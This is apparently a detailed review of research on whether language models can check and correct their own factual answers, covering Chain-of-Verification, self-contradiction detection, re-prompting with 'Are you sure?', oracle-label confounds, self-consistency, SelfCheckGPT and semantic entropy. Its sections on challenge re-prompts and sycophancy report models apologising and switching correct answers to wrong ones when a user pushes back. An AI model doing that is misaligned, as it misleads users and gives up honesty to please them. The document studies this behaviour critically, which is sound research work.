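On the 56 questions with easier lists, wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per question and right names from 0.59 to 0.38. Precision more than doubled, but the revised answers averaged only about one name each, and nearly two-thirds of the names were wrong. Wikidata contains around 600 correct answers to a typical question, so recall was close to zero before and after.

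The checking was still much better than cutting the lists to the same length at random, which would have left about 10 right names instead of 21. In terms of the deletion formula, the check removed 77% of the false claims and 36% of the true ones.

On the harder lists, the joint version also reduced both wrong entries, from 4.05 to 1.69 per question, and right ones, from 0.55 to 0.30. For the two-step and factored versions, the published counts of right and wrong entries don't match the published precision, so it is unclear how many right entries those versions dropped.

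For biographies, multiplying the FActScore by the average number of facts gives an estimate of how many true facts each text contained, and subtracting that from the total gives the number of false ones. The estimates are approximate because FActScore averages over texts, and longer biographies may be more or less accurate than short ones. The last two columns show net changes from the baseline.

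| Version | Facts per biography | True | False | Fall in true facts | Fall in false facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 | – | – |
| Joint | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 16% | 31% |
| Factored | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 20% | 42% |
| Factor and revise | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 5% | 52% |

The factor-and-revise version halved the number of false facts and lost only about half a true fact per biography, which is a good trade for most readers. The factored version, which has no separate comparison step, removed fewer false facts and lost more than three times as many true ones, so the comparison helped on both counts. The biographies didn't gain any true facts overall, so if the model replaced some errors with correct information, it lost at least as many true facts elsewhere.

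This makes one of the main comparisons less impressive. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that Llama 65B with CoVe scored 71.4, ahead of ChatGPT at 58.7 and the search-based Perplexity AI at 61.6. By the same multiplication, ChatGPT's biographies contained about 20 true facts and Perplexity's about 25, compared with about nine for Llama. Perplexity was also still ahead on very rare facts.

To check whether short texts score better merely for being short, Dhuliawala and colleagues cut Llama 2 70B Chat's biographies to ten sentences, and its score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7. Length alone therefore doesn't explain better scores, but a model may still score better by leaving out its lowest-confidence facts, which cutting the last few sentences doesn't test. Prompting Llama 65B once to include only facts it was sure of would have tested this, but the comparison didn't include such a prompt.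 It would also take far less computation, since with one checking question per fact, a draft of 16 facts needs more than thirty further prompts for the answers and comparisons alone.

Short answers are the exception. With the factored version, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. For every 100 correct answers available, the model gave about 38 before and 46 after, while its wrong answers fell from about 57 to 46. Deleting answers can't raise recall, so at least eight of the correct answers were new. Switching from the joint to the factored version raised recall from 0.42 to 0.46 and left precision at 0.50, which suggests that hiding the draft helped the model find right answers as well as reject wrong ones.

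The choice of questions is a likely reason for the gain. Dhuliawala and colleagues kept only factual questions with short answers, so that the model would be more likely to know them. A separate question can help the model produce a fact that it has learned but failed to give at first. It may not help with a topic such as the orchids of Vietnam, where the model may never have learned the facts. Part of the gain may also come from the CoVe prompts, which contained worked examples of checking and rewriting that the baseline prompt lacked.

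### Removing self-contradictions

CoVe relies on the model to ask good questions. *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a more mechanical test, in which the model writes the same sentence again and the two versions are checked for contradictions. If they contradict each other, at least one of them must be false, so the test can reveal an error without consulting an outside source.

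Their example is a description of William T. Freeman, a computer scientist. ChatGPT writes that he was born on 15 August 1955 in the United States. A small program extracts the claim and blanks out its last part, leaving "He; was born; _". ChatGPT then receives the text up to that point and writes a sentence that fills the gap, giving the year as 1960. Next, it receives both sentences with instructions to explain whether they conflict and then conclude with yes or no. If it answers yes, it receives another prompt with instructions to remove the conflicting information and keep the rest, which leaves the statement that Freeman "was born in the United States". The procedure goes through the text three times and then deletes any sentence that still contradicts its second version.

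The blank hides the claim under test, as an open question does in the factored version of CoVe. Mündler and colleagues got worse results when they asked the model to rephrase the sentence, which left it too little freedom to contradict itself, or to continue the text, which left it too much.

Freeman was born in 1957, so both years were wrong. Neither sentence was true in 63% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so choosing between them would often have kept an error. Deleting the disputed detail is safer, but it sometimes discards the right answer. In another example, ChatGPT calls the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of the PlayStation series and then, correctly, the fourth. The revised text says only that the console came out in 2013.

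Mündler and colleagues tested the procedure on 360 descriptions of 30 subjects written by four models, and people checked the contradictions by hand. The share of sentences with a contradiction ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. When ChatGPT was both writer and checker, the procedure removed 89.5% of the contradictions. A typical ChatGPT description had about ten sentences, so the procedure reduced contradictory sentences from nearly two per description to about one in every five descriptions.

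Success depended heavily on which model did the checking. When Llama 2 70B Chat checked ChatGPT's descriptions, 95% of the contradictions it reported were real, but it found fewer than half of all the contradictions, and the procedure removed only 44%. With Vicuna-13B as the checker, the procedure removed 26%. The task only requires comparing two sentences, with no knowledge of the subject, but it was still too hard for the weaker models of the time.

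The procedure also appeared to preserve the content of the descriptions. After ChatGPT revised its own descriptions, the number of "informative" facts was 100.8% of the original. But a sentence counts as informative here if it causes no contradiction, whether or not it is true. The experiment therefore does not measure precision or recall in the ordinary sense, or errors that the model makes every time.

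Those errors may well be the larger group. When Min and colleagues had people check biographies written by ChatGPT, about 42% of the facts lacked support, while Mündler and colleagues found contradictions in 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. The comparison is only a loose one, because the first figure is a share of facts, the second is a share of sentences, and they come from different texts.

However, the method catches claims that a search would miss. About 35% of ChatGPT's contradictions concerned details that the annotators could neither confirm nor refute from Wikipedia or the web. Finding the contradictions took 79 times as much text processing as writing the description, and removing them took 90 times as much, though at 2023 prices these steps cost four and five cents respectively.

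### Later tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of the original experiments on lists, short answers and biographies using current models. Other studies apply CoVe to different tasks or change the method. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) uses the factor-and-revise version on Llama 3.1 as a comparison for another method, but adds retrieved passages to the checking step, so any gain could come from the passages rather than the model's own checking. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* uses the factored version to check the steps of mathematical solutions.

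Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*. They tested CoVe and several other methods on models including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, with about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. One of the other methods was Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), in which the model comments on its own draft and uses those comments to revise it, without the separate factual questions that CoVe uses. The table gives the accuracy averaged across the models, in percent.

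| Dataset | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | CoVe | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 80.8 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 80.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 81.1 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 18.6 | 16.5 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 61.2 | 60.2 | 71.1 | 69.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 75.1 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 81.8 |
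| HumanEval (programming) | 72.7 | 60.1 | 77.0 | – |

CoVe improved on the plain prompt on six of the seven datasets. The improvement on GPQA looks very large, but I am wary of it.

GPQA's questions normally have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, but the plain prompt scored less than 19%. A score below chance suggests that many first answers were marked wrong for some reason other than a lack of knowledge, such as a format that the grading didn't accept. A second pass could fix that without correcting any facts. Tie and colleagues also give two different figures for CoVe's gain on this dataset, 18.9 points in their table and 23.2 in their text.

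HotpotQA comes closest to a test of factual recall. On it, CoVe gained 2.3 points, a single prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning gained 2.5, and Self-Refine gained 4.7. This is weak evidence that commenting on a draft can improve factual answers. The questions have short answers graded as right or wrong, so the result doesn't show whether Self-Refine would remove false claims from a biography, how many true ones it would remove, or whether a model would learn to withhold an answer it didn't know. The mathematics and programming results are even weaker evidence about factual accuracy, because in those tasks the model can find an error by redoing the work.

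Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its failed attempts before trying again, lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 11 points when run without outside tools. Tie and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that Reflexion was designed for use with such tools.

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected methods that reduce hallucination to make models less inventive. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, they tested CoVe on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 199 programming problems that ruled out more and more of the usual techniques, and 50 story prompts with up to 39 requirements each. They measured the share of techniques in the programs that did not appear in human solutions to the same problem, and how varied the wording of the stories was.

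Both measures rose slightly in most models. On the programming problems, the smallest Llama model gained up to 12.5% over its own baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a Qwen model gained 2–4%, and Mistral 7B's results ranged from 3% below its baseline to 2% above it. On stories, the gains were about 2–8%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the checking questions lead a model to consider more alternatives, but they did not test this explanation.

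The study did not measure hallucination, so it can't show that CoVe made these models both more truthful and more creative. Its measure could also count a program as inventive even if the program didn't work. When the researchers counted only programs that passed every test and respected every restriction, CoVe made almost no difference. The second pass changed what the models wrote without making it correct more often, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a corrected one.

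The most recent test, and the one closest to the original question, had less favourable results. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) ran CoVe on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They asked for facts about chemical compounds and materials, and scored the answers against public databases. Each model drafted an answer, planned questions to check it, answered them independently and revised the draft, all without outside tools.

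Among the answers that gave a molecular formula, the share of wrong ones fell from 21.7% to 18.8%. For space groups, which describe the symmetry of a crystal, it rose from 5.8% to 6.0%. For formation energies, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, it fell from 31.3% to 29.5%, after Polat and colleagues corrected for minus signs that their grading program had misread. They conclude that CoVe closed the gap on none of the three. That seems fair, although CoVe may have helped slightly with formulas. Since these percentages exclude answers that gave no value, even that drop might have come from the model withholding wrong answers rather than correcting them.

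A simpler procedure, in which the models criticised and revised their answers without separate checking questions, did no better. On formation energies, it made 55 right answers wrong and corrected 35 wrong ones, though the misread minus signs may account for some of that loss. But when a program supplied the correct value from a database, the share of wrong formulas fell to 4%.

Some of the difference from the 2023 results may be due to better models, which leave less to correct. GPT-5.5 got only 1% of its formulas wrong to begin with. But Qwen3-235B got 46% wrong, so there were still many errors to correct. The errors were concentrated among recently reported compounds, where 58% of the formulas were wrong, compared with none for well-known compounds.

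The form of the question probably matters more. When the answer is a list of politicians, CoVe can check each name with a narrower question than the original request, and the model can drop a name and still have an answer. When the request is for the formula of a recent drug, the obvious checking question just repeats the original one, and a model that drops the formula has no answer left.

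## Experiments on asking a model to reconsider its answer

The simplest form of iterative prompting is to ask a model whether it is sure, or to send it the same question again. In most controlled tests, re-prompts that implied a mistake made models less accurate, because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Neutral re-prompts mostly avoided this loss and sometimes improved accuracy, usually slightly. Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024 and graded single answers as right or wrong, so they provide little evidence about long texts, or about whether a re-prompt would get a model to say "I don't know".

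### The cost of "Are you sure?"

Krishna and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions based on popular misconceptions about health, law, politics and other subjects. One question is why Canada is part of the UK. GPT-3.5 correctly chose the option that Canada is independent. When the experimenters sent "Are you sure?", it apologised and switched to the option that Canada is part of the UK.

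Over the whole set, a single "Are you sure?" cut accuracy from about 70% to about 45%, where it stayed for the rest of the ten rounds. About 32.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 12.5% from wrong to right. Krishna and colleagues suggest that wrong answers in the conversation act as examples for the next answer. That may happen, but the plateau can be explained without it. If the two percentages are shares of all questions in the first round, the model changed 46% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 42% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the formula for repeated rounds gives a limit of 47%, close to where accuracy settled.

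Calibration error rose from 0.17 to 0.30 in the same round. Krishna and colleagues found the model consistently overconfident, so its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence must therefore have fallen from roughly 87% to 75%, while accuracy fell by about twice as much.

Models other than GPT-3.5 also lose accuracy when challenged. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. They used seven sets of questions with fixed answer options, on subjects from school science to contract law. In each of 67,640 conversations, the model gave an answer, received one of five challenges, and kept or changed its answer. The paper reports that the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on average, though the averages in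 its tables are slightly lower, at 42–44% and about 16 points. All ten models lost accuracy, from 1.3 points for Cohere's Command-XL to 35.1 points for Claude 1.3.

The wording of the challenge made a large difference:

| Challenge | Answers changed | Conversations with an apology | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | 19.9% | 7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | 23.0% | 8.1 |
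| User has a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 47.0% | 58.2% | 17.9 |
| User's teacher called the answer wrong | 54.4% | 70.3% | 22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | 45.7% | 22.9 |

Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average here, compared with 25 in the test on TruthfulQA. The two experiments used different models, questions and procedures. Laban and colleagues counted a plain "Yes" as keeping the answer, whereas Krishna and colleagues told the model to state its final answer again, which may have led it to choose afresh. They also ran GPT-3.5 with more randomness.

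Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the models' responses to the challenges reflected some knowledge of which answers were weak. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell 6.4 points, because it started at 88.4% and the break-even condition is strict at that level. These averages imply that about 72% of the answers GPT-4 changed had been right, so a user can't assume the first answer was wrong just because GPT-4 backs down under this kind of challenge.

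One of the seven tasks is to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source, the kind of judgement a model makes when checking a text for hallucinations. When they changed their verdict, eight of the ten models mostly switched from "consistent" to "inconsistent". Laban and colleagues think the models may be acting cautiously. If asked "Are you sure?", a checker like that would delete more false claims, but also more true ones. Only 5.5% of GPT-4's changes were to "inconsistent", so the same re-prompt could make one checker stricter and another more lenient.

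### Sending the question again

Krishna and colleagues also tried two re-prompts that don't question the answer. One repeated the question, and over ten rounds accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 69.1% to 74.2%, or about 42 more right answers. The other repeated the question and asked the model to find further relevant facts and use them in its answer, and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.7%. Neither caused the sudden drop that followed "Are you sure?", and calibration error changed much less from round to round.

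The extra facts seem to have added nothing to the effect of asking again, since the two gains are almost identical. The request for facts was supposed to help because people often correct themselves when they have a chance to recall what they know.

Krishna and colleagues report that their prompts beat other ways of using several answers. Repeating the question scored about 73%, against about 66% for self-consistency (a vote among independent answers) and 62.6% for a variant in which the model picks the most consistent answer. But GPT-3.5 already scored about 69% on its first answers with the new prompts, so about three of the seven points between repetition and self-consistency can't come from the later rounds. A difference in the original prompt could explain those three points.

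These are the most favourable results for simply re-asking factual questions, but they come from one model and one benchmark. The benchmark also makes wrong answers fairly easy to correct, because the right answer is always among the options.

Repetition doesn't help every model either, as the small loss for GPT-4 Turbo in the tests by Yang and colleagues showed.

### Apologies and sycophancy

Krishna and colleagues attribute the loss to apologies. GPT-3.5 began every reply to "Are you sure?" with an apology, even when its first answer was correct. Once the model has apologised for an error, it has to change something. They trace the habit to sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want, which may come from training on people's ratings of answers.

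The paper's own results only partly fit the explanation that apologies cause the errors. With a re-prompt that just repeated the question, 44% of replies began with an apology, but none did once the re-prompt also asked for facts. If apologies caused the errors, the second prompt should have done clearly better, yet both gained about five points. Unlike "Are you sure?", the better prompts also repeated the question and didn't hint at a mistake. That hint could cause both the apology and the changed answer, in which case removing the apology alone would achieve little.

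The FlipFlop results support this reading. Llama2-7b apologised in 92.7% of conversations and lost 13.7 points of accuracy, while Claude 2 apologised in 13.5% and lost 24.8. Across the ten models, the correlation between the apology rate and the accuracy loss works out at only about 0.26. The challenge "I don't think so, are you sure?" led to far fewer apologies than the remark about a teacher but reduced accuracy just as much.

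Laban and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training Mistral-7b, a small open model, on 10,000 artificial conversations. In half of them the model kept a right answer when challenged, and in the other half it corrected a wrong one. All five versions they trained almost stopped apologising, with rates between 0% and 1.4%, against about 61% for the original model. But the two versions trained on a single type of question lost 17 and 19 points of accuracy when challenged, roughly twice the original model's 9.5. A model can therefore lose a lot of accuracy while almost never apologising. The other three versions, trained on three types of question with 40 different challenges, lost only 4 to 6 points.

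The training result does fit another explanation that Laban and colleagues propose. Models may see few challenges in training, and most of those may follow real mistakes, so a model learns to change its answer when challenged. If so, training on more varied examples should help, and it did, although even the best version's accuracy fell by about 13 points on the hardest questions and challenges. Laban and colleagues point out that a small drop isn't enough on its own, because a model that never changed its answer would show no drop but would never correct an error.

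Sycophancy remains a plausible cause, but the word covers more than one behavior. If the models were deferring to authority, a challenge from someone with a PhD should have had more effect than the same challenge without the credential. It had less, with a drop of 17.9 points against 22.9. In ordinary conversation, a person who says "I don't think so" often has a reason, so it is sensible to give the remark some weight. The challenger in the experiment said it after right and wrong answers alike, so it carried no information, but the model had no way to detect this. Some of the loss may come from treating the objection as evidence, and the experiment can't separate this from a tendency to please the user.

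### When the experimenter already knows the answer

Some early experiments reported large gains from self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced several of these gains to oracle labels, the correct answers that an experimenter uses to decide whether the model should try again. They had the model answer, review its answer for problems, and answer again, for up to two rounds, both with and without the labels. With the labels, the procedure stopped as soon as an answer was right, while without them the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

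The table gives accuracy in percent. CommonSenseQA's questions about everyday knowledge are multiple-choice, and the models had to answer the HotpotQA questions from memory.

| Model | Questions | First answer | With labels | Without labels, one round | Without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
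| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases with labels, but was lower after two rounds in all six without them. The labels keep the model from changing right answers and also, in effect, signal when its last answer was wrong.

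On multiple-choice questions, knowing that an answer is wrong helps even someone who is guessing. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so two different random guesses from the remaining four would correct half of the errors on average. This would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with labels. GPT-4's accuracy would have risen from 82% to 91%, which is higher than it reached with labels.

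GPT-4's result on HotpotQA is harder to attribute to guessing, because the questions have no answer options to eliminate. With labels, GPT-4 corrected ten of its 51 wrong answers. This suggests that asking again can be worthwhile when the user has an independent reason to think an answer is wrong. But the test has only 100 questions and requires an exact match with the expected answer, so some of the corrections may only have reworded the original answer.

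How much accuracy GPT-3.5 loses when asked to reconsider its answers depends heavily on the kind of question. On CommonSenseQA, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues note that the wrong options often have some connection to the question, so a model looking for problems with its answer can usually find a reason to choose another. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time and lost little accuracy.

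### Neutral wording and low randomness

Telling a model to find problems with its answer is hardly a fair test of whether it can judge that answer. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that biased prompts and too much randomness cause the losses. They compared three prompts on six benchmarks. The first told the model to find problems with its answer and then improve it, as Huang and colleagues had done. The second asked whether the answer was correct and, if not, where the logic went wrong. The third, a neutral version, asked the model to verify whether its response was the most appropriate answer.

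The neutral wording raised average accuracy for all four models in the main comparison, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The counts for GPT-3.5 on the 1,221 questions of CommonSenseQA show how:

| Re-prompt | Right answers spoiled (of 927) | Wrong answers repaired (of 294) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find problems and improve | 149 | 32 | −117 |
| Is the answer correct? | 57 | 16 | −41 |
| Neutral | 11 | 12 | +1 |

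The neutral wording mostly stopped the model from changing its answers, including wrong ones. The changes it still made were more often improvements: the repair rate went from about two thirds of the spoiling rate to more than three times the spoiling rate. This was just enough for the repaired answers to offset the spoiled ones. Asking whether the answer is correct, which sounds even-handed to a person, still led the model to abandon 41 right answers.

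Some of the larger gains look suspicious. Across all six benchmarks, GPT-3.5 gained 38 right answers out of roughly 3,500 questions, and 16 of them came from the 100 HotpotQA questions, where accuracy rose from 31% to 47%. These questions came with the relevant context, so they tested reading more than recall. In another study, by Li and colleagues, two other versions of GPT-3.5 scored 51% and 61% on their first try at what appear to be the same questions. This suggests that something other than reading ability, such as the format of the answers, lowered the first score of 31%.

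The same doubt applies to the open Qwen 2.5 models. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 14 points on GSM8K with the neutral wording, and Liu and colleagues suggest from this that larger models correct themselves better. But its first answers scored 74.5%, compared with 85.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Even the instruction to find problems raised the larger model's score to 86.2%.

Huang and colleagues had already shown that a second prompt can make up for a poor first one. On a writing task with set constraints, self-correction with the prompts from the original Self-Refine experiment raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they wrote a fuller first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in one attempt, and self-correction reduced the score to 75.1.

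The argument about randomness is weaker than the one about wording. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. With the neutral prompt and a fixed first answer, GPT-3.5 gained 0.1 points on CommonSenseQA at temperature zero and lost 2.4 at temperature one. GPT-4 showed no such trend. Re-asking raised its score from 81% to 84.5% at temperature zero, but at the next five temperatures its first answers scored between 84.5% and 86.5%, and re-asking changed the result by at most half a point.

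Low randomness also does not prevent the loss of accuracy when the prompt is badly worded. At temperature zero, the instruction to find problems still lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA by 7.6 points. Laban and colleagues had their models pick the most probable word throughout the FlipFlop experiment. Huang and colleagues also used temperature zero when Llama 2's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 64% to 37.5% after one round.

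Milder wording does not work for every model either. Huang and colleagues asked models to check their answers and give an explanation, without mentioning problems. After two rounds, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy had fallen by half a percentage point, or one question out of 200, on both mathematics and everyday knowledge. Llama 2's had fallen by about 20 points on each.

### Reconsidering only the doubtful answers

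Laban and colleagues cite education research finding that people who change answers in multiple-choice exams usually gain by it. But students choose which answers to reconsider, whereas these experiments re-prompted the model after every question. Li, Chen and colleagues tried to make models more selective in *Confidence Matters* (2024).

One experiment ran GPT-3.5 ten times on each of 100 GSM8K problems. Its answers were consistent on 87 problems and inconsistent on 13. A follow-up prompt then told the model that there were problems in its answer and that it should find them. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.4% on the problems with consistent answers and rose from 27.7% to 39.2% on the others. Overall accuracy fell because the first group was much larger. The break-even condition predicts much of this pattern, since even a poorly targeted re-prompt can help when accuracy is only 28%. The pattern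 also suggests a practical rule of re-asking only when the model's answers are inconsistent, though 13 problems are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

Running every question ten times takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues had the model judge its own confidence. They re-prompted it to keep its answer if it was very confident and to update it otherwise. If the answer changed, they prompted the model again, noting that it had given two different answers and asking for the best one. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, sports, a letter puzzle and HotpotQA with context.

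| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | Confidence prompt | With the extra decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 70.3 | 66.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 67.9 | 64.4 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4 | 85.1 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Mistral Medium | 74.8 | 57.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

With the extra decision, all four models improved on all five benchmarks, a more consistent result than for any other re-prompt discussed here. The pattern resembles that of the neutral wording, with slightly fewer repairs and far fewer spoiled answers. On GSM8K, the later version of GPT-3.5 spoiled 6.9% of all answers and repaired 4.1% when it had to find problems. With the confidence prompt, it spoiled 2.7% and repaired 3.5%.

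Li and colleagues also varied the wording of the confidence prompt. Adding "please" raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.8 points, dropping "very" lowered it by 0.7, and adding an instruction to find problems lowered it by 1.2. These differences are between 9 and 16 questions out of 1,319, so I wouldn't conclude much about the effect of politeness.

An instruction to keep good answers has already failed on factual questions. In an appendix, Krishna and colleagues tested a re-prompt that told GPT-3.5 to evaluate the facts behind its answer, adjust the answer if it was not entirely accurate, and keep it if it found no errors. Accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped much as it did after "Are you sure?". In Li and colleagues' experiments, the confidence prompt improved the results of nearly the same model. The two experiments differed in their questions, randomness and exact wording, so it isn't clear why the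 instruction worked in one and failed in the other. But a model may well be confident in a popular misconception, in which case a confidence prompt would lead it to keep the wrong answer.

The replies show that re-asking doesn't always make a model's answers worse, and that the losses Huang and colleagues reported were due in large part to the instruction to find problems. They don't show that re-asking reliably corrects factual errors, because the gains are mostly one or two points and none of the benchmarks behind them clearly tests whether a model can recall an obscure fact without help.

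### Newer models

It is still unclear whether current models lose accuracy when a user asks them to reconsider a factual answer. Polat and colleagues and Tie and colleagues both tested newer models that criticised and revised their own answers. Accuracy appeared to fall on formation energies in the first study but rose on HotpotQA in the second. Both procedures asked for criticism, so neither directly tests the effect of asking only "Are you sure?".

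The experiment with Mistral-7b suggests that newer models could do better if their training has included more varied challenges. But newer models start with fewer errors, which makes it harder for them to correct as many answers as they change from right to wrong.

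## Experiments on asking the same question many times and comparing answers

Methods that ask the same question in several separate conversations treat disagreement between the answers as a sign that the model is guessing. Disagreement often doesn't show which answer is right, so on factual questions these methods reduce errors mostly by withholding answers, including some that would have been right.

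### What ten answers can reveal

A language model usually picks each word partly at random. If its training text often stated a fact, that fact has a high probability and appears in nearly every answer. Otherwise, many answers are about equally probable and the model gives a different one each time. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares "Lionel Messi is a", where "footballer" is a highly probable next word, with "John Smith is a", where no profession is much more probable than the others.

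Suppose a user asks ten times for the birth years of two people (both invented):

| | True year | Ten answers | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1926 | 1921, 1924, 1924, 1927, 1929, 1930, 1932, 1935, 1938, 1941 | 1924 (2 of 10) |
| Person B | 1913 | 1931 nine times, 1932 once | 1931 (9 of 10) |

The answers for Person A are so scattered that the user has good reason to reject them all. The right year isn't among them, so no rule for choosing among them could find it. Comparing samples can't detect the error in the answers for Person B, because those answers are consistent and so look like knowledge.

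### Voting for the most common answer

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the voting method. The model is prompted to reason step by step and answers the same question several times with different lines of reasoning, and the most common final answer is kept. This works well in mathematics, where correct lines of reasoning lead to the same number and mistakes often lead to different ones. When Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, voting among three answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%, and voting among nine raised it to 88.2%.

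Voting is less suited to obscure facts. Voting would return 1924 for Person A without warning, unless the user also checked the margin of votes. On the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, Krishna and colleagues' voting baseline did worse than a single answer to their better-worded prompt.

In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) distinguish answers that a model has learned but fails to produce from answers it never learned. Taking more samples can produce the first kind but not the second. They also tried weighting each vote by the model's own judgment of the answer. On 500 mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this self-assessment worked well in most settings, but no scoring method was best in all of them.

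### Scoring disagreement sentence by sentence

Voting needs short answers that either match or don't. SelfCheckGPT extends the comparison to longer texts. The model writes one main passage and then $N$ further passages from the same prompt. For each sentence in the main passage, a checking model receives one of the further passages and judges whether it supports the sentence. The score for sentence $i$ is

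$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n,$$

where $x_i^n$ is 0 if passage $n$ supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the checker gives no clear verdict. If the main text gave Person A's birth year as 1924, ten further samples like those in the table would give a score of 0.8. Person B's 1931 would score 0.1, even though it is also wrong.

Manakul and colleagues tried four other ways to score disagreement. The first measured how similar each sentence was to the closest sentence in each sample. The second generated multiple-choice questions about the sentence and compared the answers implied by the different passages. The third was based on how rarely words appeared in the samples, and the fourth used a small model trained to recognise contradictions.

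SelfCheckGPT tested all five methods on 238 passages by GPT-3 about subjects from Wikipedia, mostly people. Annotators labelled 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The paper scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision as it flags more of the errors. The method that asks a checking model scored 93.4, and the contradiction model scored 92.5. Even the rare-word method scored 85.6, so an invented detail can often be detected just because its words don't recur in the other answers.

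But random flagging would have scored 73, because most sentences contained errors. A harder test excluded passages that were invented throughout and counted only seriously wrong sentences as errors. On that test, the best method scored 53, against 30 for random flagging. Comparing sentences with the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article instead of the model's own samples raised the score to 65. SelfCheckGPT is therefore better at recognising that a model knows little about a subject than at finding the false sentences in a mostly accurate text, which is what an editor would need.

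The best method also needs many prompts, roughly 160 to check a passage of about eight sentences against 20 samples. Fewer samples may be enough, since using four instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of words but the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. If $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

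$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log p(c).$$

In the simpler version, $p(c)$ is the share of samples in group $c$. Using natural logarithms, ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten that all differ in meaning give 2.30. Person A's birth years give 2.16 and Person B's give 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple mathematics. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and graded a separate answer generated with little randomness. On average, a randomly chosen right answer had a 79% chance of having lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning reached 69%, and asking the model whether its answer was true reached 70%.

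To check biographies written by GPT-4, researchers split each one into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and compared three new answers with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true. The result adds to the evidence from Chain-of-Verification that open questions work well, but the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people.

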